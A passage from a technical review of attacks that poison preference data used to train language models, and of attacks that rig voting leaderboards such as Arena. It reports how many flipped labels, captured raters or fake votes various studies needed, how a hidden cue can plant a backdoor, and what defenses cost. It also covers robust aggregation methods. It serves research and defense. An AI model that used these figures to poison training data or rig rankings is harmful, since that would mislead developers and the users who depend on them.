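*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap between preferring an answer and writing it. In each DPO run, 10% of the preference pairs were false, and the rest came from HH-RLHF. Training raised the share of false pairs in which the model preferred the attacker's answer from 6.5% to 98.7% for one small model and from 1.3% to 99.6% for another. On new prompts, however, this preference carried over only partly to the answers the models wrote, possibly because DPO rewards a model for making one answer more likely relative to another, which it can do without making the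 first answer likely. In a 2023 study of poisoned human feedback, Rando and Tramèr also found that training with a reward model was more resistant to poisoning than expected.

### Aimed and random reversals

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence, in *SAFER*, that which labels are reversed matters more than how many. They trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons from two public safety datasets. In some runs they reversed labels at random, and in others they reversed the same number but only on the comparisons that carried the most information about safety. The table shows how well the resulting models did on the safety part of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

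| Labels reversed | 1B model, random | 1B model, aimed | 3B model, random | 3B model, aimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 94.7 | 86.9 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 | 94.5 | 84.2 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 78.1 | 93.9 | 82.2 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 93.9 | 75.1 |

(1B and 3B are the models' sizes, one and three billion parameters.)

At 0.5%, the team reversed about 510 labels, almost the same number as in the drug example. Targeted reversals more than doubled the error rate of both models, while random ones had no clear effect. Even ten times as many random reversals did much less damage to safety scores than 510 targeted ones.

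A developer who watched only general quality would have noticed the random label errors but missed the targeted ones. Reversing 5% of labels at random lowered both models' chat scores by about five points, from 89 to 84 or 85. Reversing the same share of targeted labels left chat scores slightly higher than before.

Shi and colleagues assume a well-informed attacker, since ranking the comparisons by importance required the whole dataset and a model trained on it. Their target was also broader than a single drug, because both datasets are entirely about safety. The experiment stopped at the reward model, so it doesn't show how much less safe a language model trained on the reward model's scores would become.

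The damage also grows more slowly as the attack gets larger. In the smaller model, the first 0.5% of aimed reversals caused a loss of 9 points, and the next 4.5% caused a loss of 11 more. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports a similar finding from *PoisonBench*, a 2024 benchmark for attacks on preference data, and describes the effect as log-linear in the share of bad data. If each doubling of the share adds about the same amount of damage, the first few bad labels do the most harm.

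### The first experiments, from 2024

Researchers had reported effects from small shares of bad data before these studies. Shi and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which bad data had an effect at 0.3% and 0.5% of the total. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, used between 1% and 5% bad data and traced the effect from the reward model to the language model.

Their attacker wanted a language model to mention a company, organization or group of people, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favorably or unfavorably. The team added 3,500 false comparisons to a dataset of 349,000, and 2,000 to another of 44,000. The attacker wrote the answers and chose the labels, which gave it more power than a manipulated rater usually has.

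A poisoned reward model usually preferred an answer with the desired mention to the answer that honest raters had preferred. On the smaller dataset, it did so 88% of the time on average, compared with 22% for a reward model trained on honest data. On the larger dataset, the figures were 90% and 65%. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72% and 73%, so the usual test of a reward model did not reveal the poisoning.

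To train the language model, the team generated 32 answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score, and trained the model on the kept answers. They then repeated the process twice. They tested six names with two attitudes on two datasets, for a total of 24 cases. In 18 of them, the desired mentions became more common with each round and reached at least 10% of answers. Unfavorable mentions were harder to produce than favorable ones. In ten of the twelve favorable cases, the model ended up mentioning the name favorably in at least 95% of its answers, including answers to prompts that had nothing to do with the name.

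The attack usually failed if the language model rarely made the desired mention before this stage, and it always succeeded if the mention appeared in more than 5.3% of the model's initial samples. The initial models made the mention more often than they otherwise would have, because the team had also put the attacker's answers into the data for an earlier training stage. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that an attacker who could manipulate only the reward model's data would probably succeed only with names that the language model already mentions often. A captured rater who only compares answers can influence only that data, so the 18 successes overstate what such a rater could do with the same share of labels.

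### Number of bad examples or share of the data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a larger dataset often doesn't dilute an attack. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text, and added a fixed number of bad documents. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish whenever a hidden cue appeared in the prompt. At every size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

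Souly and colleagues found the same pattern at a later stage, when training existing models on example conversations. The number of bad examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This result needs careful interpretation, because the attack concerned harmful requests, and the team always included as many honest examples of refusing such requests as bad examples of obeying them. All the additional clean data was about harmless requests, so the attacker's share of the whole dataset fell, but its share of the examples about harmful requests stayed at one-half.

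A larger dataset helps only to the extent that it adds honest labels on the topic under attack, as the drug example also shows. If the dataset grows from 100,000 comparisons to a million but none of the new honest labels are about the drug, the attacker's 500 false labels are still 71% of the labels on that topic. If honest labels about the drug also grow tenfold, to 2,000, the attacker's share falls to 20%.

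Souly and colleagues did not test preference labels, and the evidence on whether their result carries over is mixed. The user-feedback study suggests that it does, since 100 bad votes remained effective among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest this happens because the bad votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary votes mostly push it in unrelated directions and so don't cancel them. But their ordinary votes came from a general dataset, so the experiment provides little evidence about attacks on a subject that many honest users also rate. Yang and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a 2025 theoretical analysis, in which Nika and others found that the number of false comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

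The two findings are compatible if the honest data in the theory grows in every direction, including the attacker's. A fixed number of bad labels would then be enough to manipulate the model on subjects that honest raters rarely see, but not on subjects they see often. A direct test would vary the number of honest preference labels about the target subject separately from the number about other subjects, but no experiment has done this yet.

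When bad examples contain a hidden cue, honest examples on the same subject may not contradict them. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) even found cases where adding clean examples made an attack stronger. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 600 examples that answered requests for a bird's name with an outdated one. Every request contained the same cue. The model then answered about 8% of other prompts with the cue as if it lived in the nineteenth century. When the team added 20,000 similar examples with current names and no cue, the share rose to 72%. Answers to prompts without the cue remained mostly normal.

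Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. If every example has both the cue and an outdated name, the data can't show whether the outdated names depend on the cue or apply to all questions about birds. Clean examples without the cue show that they depend on it. The number of bad examples still mattered. In a second model, with the same total amount of training, 600 bad examples produced the effect in 77% of answers, but 100 produced it in 8%. These experiments also used example answers instead of preference labels. If preference training behaves the same way, honest labels on a topic would protect users in general but would not remove behavior tied to a cue.

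In Souly and colleagues' experiments, larger models were no safer than smaller ones, but the largest had 13 billion parameters. The preference experiments used models with at most 11 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems have, and did not include the later safety training and checks that a large developer might apply.

### From labels to raters

In all of these experiments, the researchers edited the data themselves, so they didn't have to bribe a rater, pass an identity check or wait for the right item to appear. Estimating how many raters it would take to produce the same share of bad labels requires assumptions about how many items each rater labels and who chooses those items.

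If each item gets one label and captured raters have average workloads, supplying 0.5% of the labels takes 0.5% of the raters. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, call reversing 30% of labels a "severe stress test". That would take 30% of the raters, so attacks that large look implausible.

The table converts the label counts in the drug example into numbers of people, assuming that everyone on the project does the same amount of work. That amount is the average in three real datasets. In the third and fourth columns, captured raters can choose or write their own items and supply 500 labels on the drug. In the last column, the developer assigns items at random and the drug accounts for 200 of the 100,000 comparisons.

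| Labels per rater | Raters on the project | Captured raters who label only the drug | Captured raters who spend a tenth of their work on it | Captured raters needed under random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,473, as in HH-RLHF | 68 | 1 | 4 | about 35 |
| 65, as in Community Alignment | 1,540 | 8 | 78 | about 770 |
| 18, as in PRISM | 5,520 | 28 | 277 | about 2,760 |

If items are assigned to raters at random, captured raters must make up more than half of the workforce to supply more than half of the labels on the drug. The false labels can still be a tiny share of the total. If 200 of 100,000 labels concern the drug, 101 false ones would outnumber the 99 honest ones.

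The lower figures are more accurate for datasets such as HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, where raters wrote most or all of their own prompts. The fourth column is based on the assumption that captured raters do mostly ordinary work, because a rater who asked only about one drug would be easy to notice. Where a service trains its model on users' votes, one busy account could cast 200 bad votes, the number used in the study by Hillel and colleagues.

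The conversion is harder for Shi and colleagues' experiment, because the attacker had to reverse particular labels scattered across the dataset. If each rater had labeled 65 randomly assigned examples, the 510 targets would be spread over about 440 of some 1,575 raters, or 28%. With HH-RLHF's workloads, practically every rater would have labeled at least one target. An attacker who controlled a tenth of the raters would control only about 51 of the 510 targets. They could still reverse the most informative of their 10,200 labels, but these would generally be less informative than the best 510 in the whole dataset. The experiment doesn't measure how much weaker the attack would be.

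Having several people judge each item raises the number of raters needed again. Suppose the developer assigns three raters to each item at random and trains on the majority label. If honest raters always agree, an attacker can reverse an item only by controlling at least two of its three raters. With a captured share $s$ of the workforce, this happens on a share

$$3s^2(1-s) + s^3$$

of items. To reverse 0.5% of all labels, the attacker would need about 4.1% of the raters, eight times as many as with one rater per item. The number falls when honest raters sometimes disagree, because one captured vote on an item is then sometimes enough.

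## Measurements on public model leaderboards

Outsiders rarely see a company's preference data, so most poisoning studies use small models and public datasets. Leaderboards that rank AI models allow a more direct measurement. The best known is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), where visitors vote for one of two unnamed models. The site uses a Bradley-Terry fit to turn the votes into a score for each model, then ranks the models by score. Arena publishes its ranking code and samples of its votes, so researchers can change a few votes, repeat the fit and see exactly how the ranking changes.

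Reward models use the same kind of fit to score each answer, while Arena gives each model a single score. Votes on a poem and on a tax question therefore change the same number, and working out their effect doesn't require predicting how a neural network will generalize from a label to other prompts. Arena scales the scores so that a 400-point gap gives the stronger model 10-to-1 odds of winning. The stronger model should win 51.4% of the time with a 10-point gap and 57% with a 50-point gap.

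A small change in scores can also change a ranking. If two models are one point apart, a shift of just over one point reverses their order. In a reward model with $\beta = 5$, a shift of about the same size would change the odds of one answer over another by only about 3%. The number of votes needed to change a ranking is therefore a poor guide to the number needed to noticeably change a trained model.

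Leaderboard votes can still affect which models people get to use. According to Arena's *FAQ*, developers test unreleased models on the site under code names, and visitors can influence "which models move forward". Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* allows a developer to test several variants and receive private results after at least 1,000 votes. If the developer releases whichever variant scores highest, a lead of a few points is enough to determine the choice. Arena also gives developers conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models.

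### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes whose removal would change the top model on a leaderboard. In a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place.

Trying every possible pair of votes would mean more than a billion fits, so the team estimated each vote's effect from a single fit. Let $x_n$ be a list with $+1$ for the first model in vote $n$, $-1$ for the second and 0 for all others. Let $y_n$ be 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and let $p_n$ be the chance of winning that the scores gave it. Giving vote $n$ slightly more weight changes the gap between models $i$ and $j$ in proportion to

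$$(e_i - e_j)^\top H^{-1} x_n\,(y_n - p_n),$$

where $e_i - e_j$ picks out the gap and $H$ measures how firmly the existing votes hold the scores in place. The last factor is large when the result was a surprise. The team removed the votes that did most to support the current order, then repeated the fit to check that the order had really changed. For about 50,000 votes, this took under three minutes on a personal computer.

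The second fit confirms every change the team reports. But the method can miss changes, because several votes may matter together even when none looks important alone. A later paper, *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026), suggests how large such misses can be. Its search had to remove 179 of 10,501 votes about web development to change the top model, while Huang, Shen and colleagues changed it by removing 18. A ranking is therefore at least as fragile as such counts indicate, and may be more so.

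In both of the decisive Chatbot Arena votes, a GPT-4 version lost to a far weaker model. One prompt asked how to package Python code, and the other asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. The team showed the answers to GPT-5.1, which judged both times that a typical user would prefer GPT-4's. The voters may have been careless, mischievous or unusual in their tastes, and the data can't show which.

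Removing votes at random does far less damage. Huang, Shen and colleagues ran 100 trials, each removing a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575. The top model stayed the same in 77 of them. First place never changed in the eight other datasets they tested, which included basketball and tennis results.

Accounting for confidence intervals makes rankings harder to change but doesn't prevent it. Arena used to let models share a rank when their intervals overlapped, and under that system, changing which models were in first place required removing 29 votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, which counted one model as overtaking another only if its whole interval lay above the other's. This required about 13 times as many changes on average, but rankings in several datasets could still be changed within the limit of 5% of votes.

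### Fragility follows the gap between scores

The two GPT-4 versions had nearly equal scores. When Huang, Shen and colleagues deleted every comparison involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 of the remaining comparisons to change the leader, instead of two. When they deleted the models in second to fifth place, they had to remove 63. A larger lead over the nearest rival makes the top model harder to displace, as a larger margin of victory makes an election harder to overturn.

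MT-bench was much more robust. This older test has 80 questions designed to separate strong models from weak ones. Its 3,355 votes came from 58 expert raters, mostly graduate students. Changing the top model from GPT-4 to Claude-v1 required removing 92 votes, or 2.7% of the total. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the expert raters and careful questions explain this robustness. That is plausible, but MT-bench also compares only six models, which leaves fewer close rivals, and the study doesn't separate these explanations.

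The team also compared human votes with votes cast by language models. The table shows how many votes had to be removed to push a model out of the top group on Chatbot Arena, first from a set of 57,477 human votes and then from a set of 49,938 language model votes.

| Top group | Human votes removed | AI votes removed |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 2 | 9 |
| Top 3 | 29 | 24 |
| Top 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Top 10 | 1 | 1 |
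| Top 20 | 1 | 2 |

Neither human nor AI judges are consistently more fragile. On MT-bench the comparison reverses for first place, which changes after removing 40 of 2,400 AI votes or 92 of 3,355 human votes. The numbers vary more from row to row than between the two columns, probably because each row depends on how close two particular models are.

### Attackers who must add votes

A bribed voter can't delete other people's votes. On the same 57,477 votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed the top model by reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine. On MT-bench, even adding 5% more votes didn't change the top model. Their attacker could choose which two models to compare, whereas Arena chooses the pair for its visitors. With 64 models and random pairing, a particular pair comes up about once in 2,000 comparisons.

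A simple calculation shows how the cost depends on the gap. Suppose a model has won half of its $N$ comparisons against opponents whose scores stay fixed. Adding $k$ wins raises its score by $400\log_{10}(1 + 2k/N)$ points, so closing a gap of $g$ points takes

$$k = \frac{N}{2}\left(10^{g/400} - 1\right)$$

extra wins.

| Gap to close | Model with 1,000 votes | With 10,000 | With 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
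| 1 point | 3 | 29 | 144 |
| 5 points | 15 | 146 | 730 |
| 20 points | 61 | 610 | 3,050 |
| 50 points | 167 | 1,668 | 8,338 |

The score of an unreleased model with the minimum 1,000 votes is therefore easy to shift. Even without an attack, the score has a standard error of about 11 points, so a developer would have trouble noticing a small shift caused by manipulation.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with Arena's developers and used past votes to estimate how many votes an attacker would need to raise a model's rank. They assumed that the attacker could recognize the target model's answers 95% of the time. They estimated that raising Llama-13B four places, from 129th to 125th, would take 381 votes, and that raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first would take 3,127.

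The difference comes mainly from how many votes each model already had. Llama-13B had 2,443, and the attack added 16% to that total, while Claude had 47,703 and needed less than 7% more. The larger relative increase for the low-ranked Llama-13B suggests that it had a wider gap to close. The gaps between Claude's successive ranks were also uneven. It took 322 votes to reach fourth place, 2,367 to reach third and 3,127 to reach first, so most of the votes were needed to move from fourth to third.

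These counts include only votes on the target model, which appeared in about 1.5% of comparisons. To cast 3,127 such votes, the attacker had to open about 206,000 comparisons, and the 381 votes for Llama-13B took about 24,000. The number of comparisons could be lower for a new model, because the April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let Arena show new and leading models more often than others.

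An attacker can waste fewer comparisons by also voting dishonestly when the target model is absent. As with burying, this works because a model's Bradley-Terry score depends on how its rivals do against everyone else. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested this on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. They report that hundreds of added votes can improve a model's rank. Their main simulations added 20,000 votes, a little over 1% of the existing total, and raised six models by about ten places on average. Voting only when the target appeared raised them by about four. Even when the target never appeared, the attack raised it by five or six places.

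Those gains came in the idealized case, where the attacker always knew which models had written the answers, and the six models started at about 92nd place on average. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, where the attacker identified each answer's model automatically, the average gains were three to five places. As many as 100,000 simultaneous honest votes reduced the gains by only about one place.

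### What happens as a leaderboard grows

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, measured how the number of dishonest votes needed to raise a model's rank changes with the size of the dataset. They started from about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Moving a model up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes, or 2% of the starting number, and 10,000 could move some models up to 20 places. The best predictor of how easily a model could climb was the number of models scoring up to 50 points above it. When many models have similar scores, a small rise in score moves a model past several others.

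The team then varied the dataset from a quarter of its original size to twice that size, always manipulating 10% of the votes. The gains in rank stayed nearly constant, so the number of dishonest votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. At that rate, matching the effect of the 2,000 votes would take 100,000 on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes. Some attacks on training data, by contrast, needed nearly the same number of bad examples regardless of dataset size.

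The formula for $k$ gives the same result, because $k$ is proportional to $N$ when the gap stays fixed. Fleisig and colleagues made their larger datasets by resampling the original votes, which keeps the gaps roughly unchanged. On a real leaderboard, new models join and gaps change. If two models are equally good, the gap between their fitted scores tends to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ as votes accumulate. The number of votes needed to swap them then grows only as $\sqrt{N}$, as on an evenly split panel. More votes therefore protect clear differences between models much better than the order of nearly equal models.

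Leaderboard rankings can be manipulated without false votes. Fleisig and colleagues added up to 10,000 honest results from languages in which the target model did well, and some models rose by 15 places. They also tested adding ten copies of an existing model that often lost to the target but did better against the target's rivals. One model again rose by 15 places, though most rose by between one and seven. Near-copies changed the scores for the same reason in the Paris experiment on reward models.

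### Defenses

Huang, Nasr and colleagues told Arena about the weakness in August 2024, and Min and colleagues contacted the site the next month. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users. It worked with the first team to add logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors. In a note in that team's January 2025 paper, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* lists Sybil attacks, in which one person controls many accounts, among its security concerns.

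These defenses mostly make an attack more expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that an attack would cost about $440 without them, nearly all of it for learning to recognize the target's answers. If the site limited each account to 100 comparisons, moving Claude from fifth to first would take more than 2,000 accounts. Refusing repeated prompts would add about $2.20 for each new prompt. That comes to roughly $7,000 if the site refuses only prompts from earlier votes, and over $450,000 if every comparison needs a new prompt. Arena currently invites visitors to submit as many prompts and votes as they like.

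Checks on the votes themselves have had mixed results in simulations:

| Defense | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Suspend a voter after 100 identical votes in a row | Removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack |
| Flag voters whose choices differ from normal voting | Caught some attacks, but only 20% once attackers cast about a fifth of their votes normally |
| Discard a vote against any model with over a 70% chance of winning | Reduced the average gain from about ten places to six or seven |

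All three results come from Min and colleagues. In the second case, voting normally a fifth of the time reduced the attackers' gain by less than 15%. The third defense would probably have discarded the two votes that decided first place in the study by Huang, Shen and colleagues. It would also discard honest votes from people who prefer the weaker model's answer, making the existing ranking harder to correct.

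A leaderboard can also publish slightly inaccurate scores. Attackers who copy the public ranking to look normal then reveal themselves, because their votes follow the errors. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that more noise made attackers easier to catch but also put more models in the wrong order in the published ranking.

Fleisig and colleagues tried to counter copied models by changing the fit so that wins by higher-ranked models count for more. At the setting they preferred, the largest gain from ten copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81. With the weighting at full strength, the average gain rose to 4.39. They also propose giving each group of similar prompts equal weight, so that a large number of prompts in one language would count for less, but they haven't tested this.

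Arena now also shows a rank spread beside each rank, giving the best and worst positions consistent with the confidence intervals. If a model's votes date from a private test, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Arena promised a version of this rule in its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues that criticized private testing. It also estimated in the reply that choosing the best of 50 private variants would inflate a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the effect would fade as new votes came in. New votes also dilute dishonest ones from the test period, but only if the attacker stops voting when the model is released.

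## Medians, robust losses and the filtering of suspect raters

Arena's defenses mostly try to keep dishonest votes out. A developer can also assume that some will get through, and combine the votes in a way that limits their effect. Statisticians have worked on this problem since at least 1960, in a field called robust statistics.

### Means and medians

Suppose nine honest raters score an answer from 0 to 10 and give it 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The mean is 7.3, and the median, the middle score, is 7. If two captured raters add zeros, the mean drops to 6.0 but the median stays at 7.

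The breakdown point of a rule for combining scores is the smallest share of scores an attacker must corrupt to make the result arbitrarily wrong. If scores have no limits, the mean's breakdown point is practically zero, because a single extreme score can move it anywhere. The median's is one half, because the median stays within the range of the honest scores as long as they outnumber the false ones.

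Real rating scales have upper and lower limits, which makes the comparison between the mean and the median less one-sided. On a scale from 0 to 10, one rater in a panel of 11 can move the mean by at most about 0.9 points. To push the result to 10, an attacker must control all 11 raters with the mean, but only six with the median.

The median can also jump. Suppose five honest raters give an answer 2 and four give it 9. The median is 2 and the mean is 5.1. If two captured raters add 9s, the median rises to 9, while the mean rises only to 5.8. A high breakdown point doesn't prevent this, because it only keeps the median between the lowest and highest honest scores, here 2 and 9. Two false scores move the median one place along the ordered list of honest scores, so the size of the shift depends on the gap between neighboring scores at that place. In the first panel, the shift would be at most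 one point.

Preference votes involve the same trade-off. If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, the median is the majority's choice and the mean is A's share of the vote. An ordinary reward model behaves like a mean because it fits that share. If honest raters split 60–40 for A and an attacker makes a random tenth of them vote for B, A's share falls to 54% and its fitted reward lead falls from 0.41 to 0.16, but the majority still chooses A. The median does worse when raters are evenly split. On a panel of 10,001 where each honest rater is equally likely to choose A or B, 100 raters captured to vote for A raise its chance of winning the majority from 50% to 84%, but raise its expected share only from 50% to 50.5%.

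### Rankings with near-ties

Rankings have a median too. The ranking that Kemeny's rule chooses is called the Kemeny median because it has the smallest total distance to the ballots. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders.

Two rankings can differ only so much, so a single breakdown point reveals little. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, use a breakdown function instead. For each $\delta$ between 0 and 1, it gives the smallest share of ballots an attacker must change to reverse at least a share $\delta$ of the pairs in the result:

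$$\varepsilon^*(\delta) = \inf\Big\{\varepsilon > 0 : \sup_{q:\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\varepsilon} d\big(T(p),T(q)\big) \ge \delta\Big\}.$$

Here $p$ describes the honest ballots, $q$ the ballots after the attack, $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$ the share that changed, and $T$ the rule. For the Kemeny median, a simple attack gives an upper bound on this function. The attack replaces ballots that match the winning ranking with the exact reverse of that ranking. In one example with four options, changing less than 5% of the ballots was enough to reverse the order of at least half of the six pairs of options.

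Near-ties are the main weakness. Suppose 51 of 100 raters rank four answers A, B, C, D and the other 49 rank them B, A, C, D. Changing two ballots is enough to put B first, but putting D above C takes 51. Goibert and colleagues compare this with fake reviews, which can cheaply lift a product above its closest alternatives. The two GPT-4 versions on Chatbot Arena also changed places because they were nearly tied.

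Their remedy is to allow ties. Downward Merge starts from the Kemeny median and ties options whose head-to-head results are close enough to 50–50. Choosing which options to tie is complicated because two options can each be close to a third without being close to each other. If B beats C with 52%, C beats D with 51% and B beats D with 70%, a developer who allows ties only when the winner has at most 60% can tie C with B or with D, but not all three.

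In tests with four options, ties often made the ranking much harder to change and barely increased its average distance from the ballots. Part of the gain arises because the team's main measure of damage ignores attacks that only turn a tie into a win. Such an attack could still matter in AI training. NVIDIA's team left tied items out of its training data, so an attacker who pushed a pair just past the limit for a tie would add a label to that data.

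The choice of aggregation rule affects both how many hostile voters it takes to corrupt a ranking and how large the errors are. Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, simulated 3,000 voters ranking seven options, with up to 45% of voters submitting the reverse of the true ranking. Copeland's rule began to fail at a smaller share of hostile voters than the Borda count did, but it made smaller errors when the share was larger. The voters pooled their rankings by exchanging messages with neighbors, so the failures at small shares may partly reflect incomplete communication.

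### Estimating one true ranking

Stronger protection is possible if honest raters all try to report the same ranking and differ only by random error. The Mallows model describes such raters. Given a true ranking $\pi^*$ and a noise level $\phi$ between 0 and 1, a rater submits the ranking $\pi$ with probability proportional to

$$\phi^{\,d(\pi,\pi^*)},$$

where $d$ is the number of pairs in the wrong order. With three options and $\phi = 0.5$, a rater gives the true ranking 38% of the time and its reverse 5% of the time. At $\phi = 1$, all rankings are equally likely.

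Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, let an attacker see every honest ballot and then replace a share $\varepsilon$ of them, where $\varepsilon$ is below 10%. They measure error by counting how many places each option has moved from its true position, squaring these numbers, adding them up and taking the square root. With enough ballots, their method almost always keeps this error below a constant times

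$$\frac{\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\phi}.$$

The number of options doesn't appear in the bound. Under the Borda count, by contrast, more options make burying easier.

Liu and Moitra's method, like the closely related Borda count, sorts options by their average position on the ballots, but it estimates that average in a way that resists false ballots. Methods of this kind look for ballots that increase the spread of the data. To move one option's average position by one place in a long list, an attacker with 5% of the ballots must put that option 20 places from its average position on honest ballots. If the variance of honest positions is 4, the false ballots raise the overall variance to about 23. A developer who knows how much honest ballots should vary can detect the excess and reduce the weight of the ballots that cause it.

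But the expected variation depends on the true ranking, which the developer is trying to find. Liu and Moitra begin with a rough estimate of the ranking, whose error is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ instead of roughly $\varepsilon$. They then compare each ballot with this estimate and count, for each option, how many others have moved past it in either direction. When the estimate is nearly right, these counts are almost independent across options, so their expected variation is easy to calculate. They use this variation to improve the estimate of the ranking, then use the new ranking to improve the estimate of the variation, and repeat the process.

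The guarantee requires far more ballots than most preference datasets provide. For $m$ options and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of false ballots, it requires $(m/\varepsilon)^2$ ballots, times logarithmic factors. With five answers and 5% false ballots, that is at least 10,000 rankings of the same five answers, but InstructGPT's raters each ranked a different set.

The method also offers little when the list is short and raters mostly agree. Under the Mallows model, honest raters put two neighboring options in the right order with probability $1/(1+\phi)$. An attacker who captures raters at random therefore needs a share $(1-\phi)/2$ of them to reverse the majority on that pair. At $\phi = 0.5$ that share is 25%, so simple majorities would withstand a coalition of 10%. Liu and Moitra's method is most useful when $1-\phi$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the share of false ballots. In that case,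 with 5% false ballots, honest raters would typically misplace each option by 20 places or more.

### Removing suspect voters from pairwise comparisons

Most preference data consists of comparisons of two answers, so a method that needs complete rankings doesn't apply directly. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) studies comparisons made by honest voters, who follow the Bradley-Terry model, and hostile voters, who may collude. Computer scientists call participants "Byzantine" if they may behave in any way.

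The analysis starts from Rank-Centrality, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. An imaginary walker moves between options, going from one to another more often if the second usually beats the first. Each option's score is the share of time the walker spends there. With honest voters, the scores approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate.

When a fixed share of voters is hostile, more comparisons make the estimated strengths more precise but don't correct them. Suppose option A is three times as strong as option B, so honest voters choose A 75% of the time. If a fifth of voters always choose B, A wins only 60% of comparisons and appears to be 1.5 times as strong. Datar and colleagues prove that such an attack can leave an error roughly proportional to the hostile share. The attackers need to know which option in each pair is stronger, but they don't need to see anyone else's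 votes.

Byzantine Spectral Ranking removes suspect voters before it calculates scores:

1. For each option, it asks a random group of voters to compare that option with all of its assigned rivals.
2. It divides the rivals into two groups, in every possible way, and gives each voter a total for each division. A vote for the option counts as +1 against rivals in one group and −1 against rivals in the other.
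3. It uses a median to estimate the normal total and marks voters who are far from it.
4. If it marks more voters than chance would explain, it removes them.

A coalition that supports the option against some rivals and opposes it against others will stand out under the matching division, even if none of its individual votes looks odd. The method doesn't try to catch every hostile voter, because those it misses vote so much like honest voters that they do limited damage.

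With ten rivals there are 1,024 divisions to check, and with 20 there are more than a million. A faster version checks the rivals in small batches. Both versions work for any share of hostile raters below one half, if there are enough options and comparisons. But with the thresholds used in the proof, the fast version wouldn't remove anyone until there were more than $10^{21}$ options. Until then, it would give the same scores as Rank-Centrality.

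In their experiments, Datar and colleagues therefore used lower thresholds, which the proof doesn't cover. They simulated 200 options with 100 voters per pair. When about 30% of voters always chose the weaker option, Rank-Centrality's ranking had almost no correlation with the true one. The attack that worked best against the fast version had all hostile voters follow the same random ranking, and even then the fast version's error was about half of Rank-Centrality's. The filter also reduced errors in most tests on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. It improved the order of the sushi only slightly, because five of the ten had similar scores.

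No method can reliably recover the honest voters' scores from votes alone once half of the voters are hostile. Suppose half vote according to one set of scores and half according to a very different set. The data look the same whichever half is honest, so any method must produce the same scores in both cases, and those scores can't be close to both sets. To tell which half is honest, a developer would need information from outside the votes, such as answers it had checked itself.

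The filter suits leaderboards better than ordinary RLHF data, since it needs many people to compare one option with many rivals.

### Training losses that tolerate flipped labels

Other researchers have changed the training loss so that it works with ordinary preference data. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add an adjustable correction $\delta_i$ to each comparison. Their method, R3M, learns the corrections and the scores together, by minimizing the sum over comparisons of

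$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(-(r(y_i^+)-r(y_i^-)+\delta_i)\big)\Big) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|.$$

A positive correction explains a surprising label as a mistake, so the scores don't have to change as much to fit it. The penalty $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, keeps most corrections at zero. For given scores, the best correction is

$$\delta_i = \max\Big(0,\ \ln\big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}-1\big) - \big(r(y_i^+)-r(y_i^-)\big)\Big).$$

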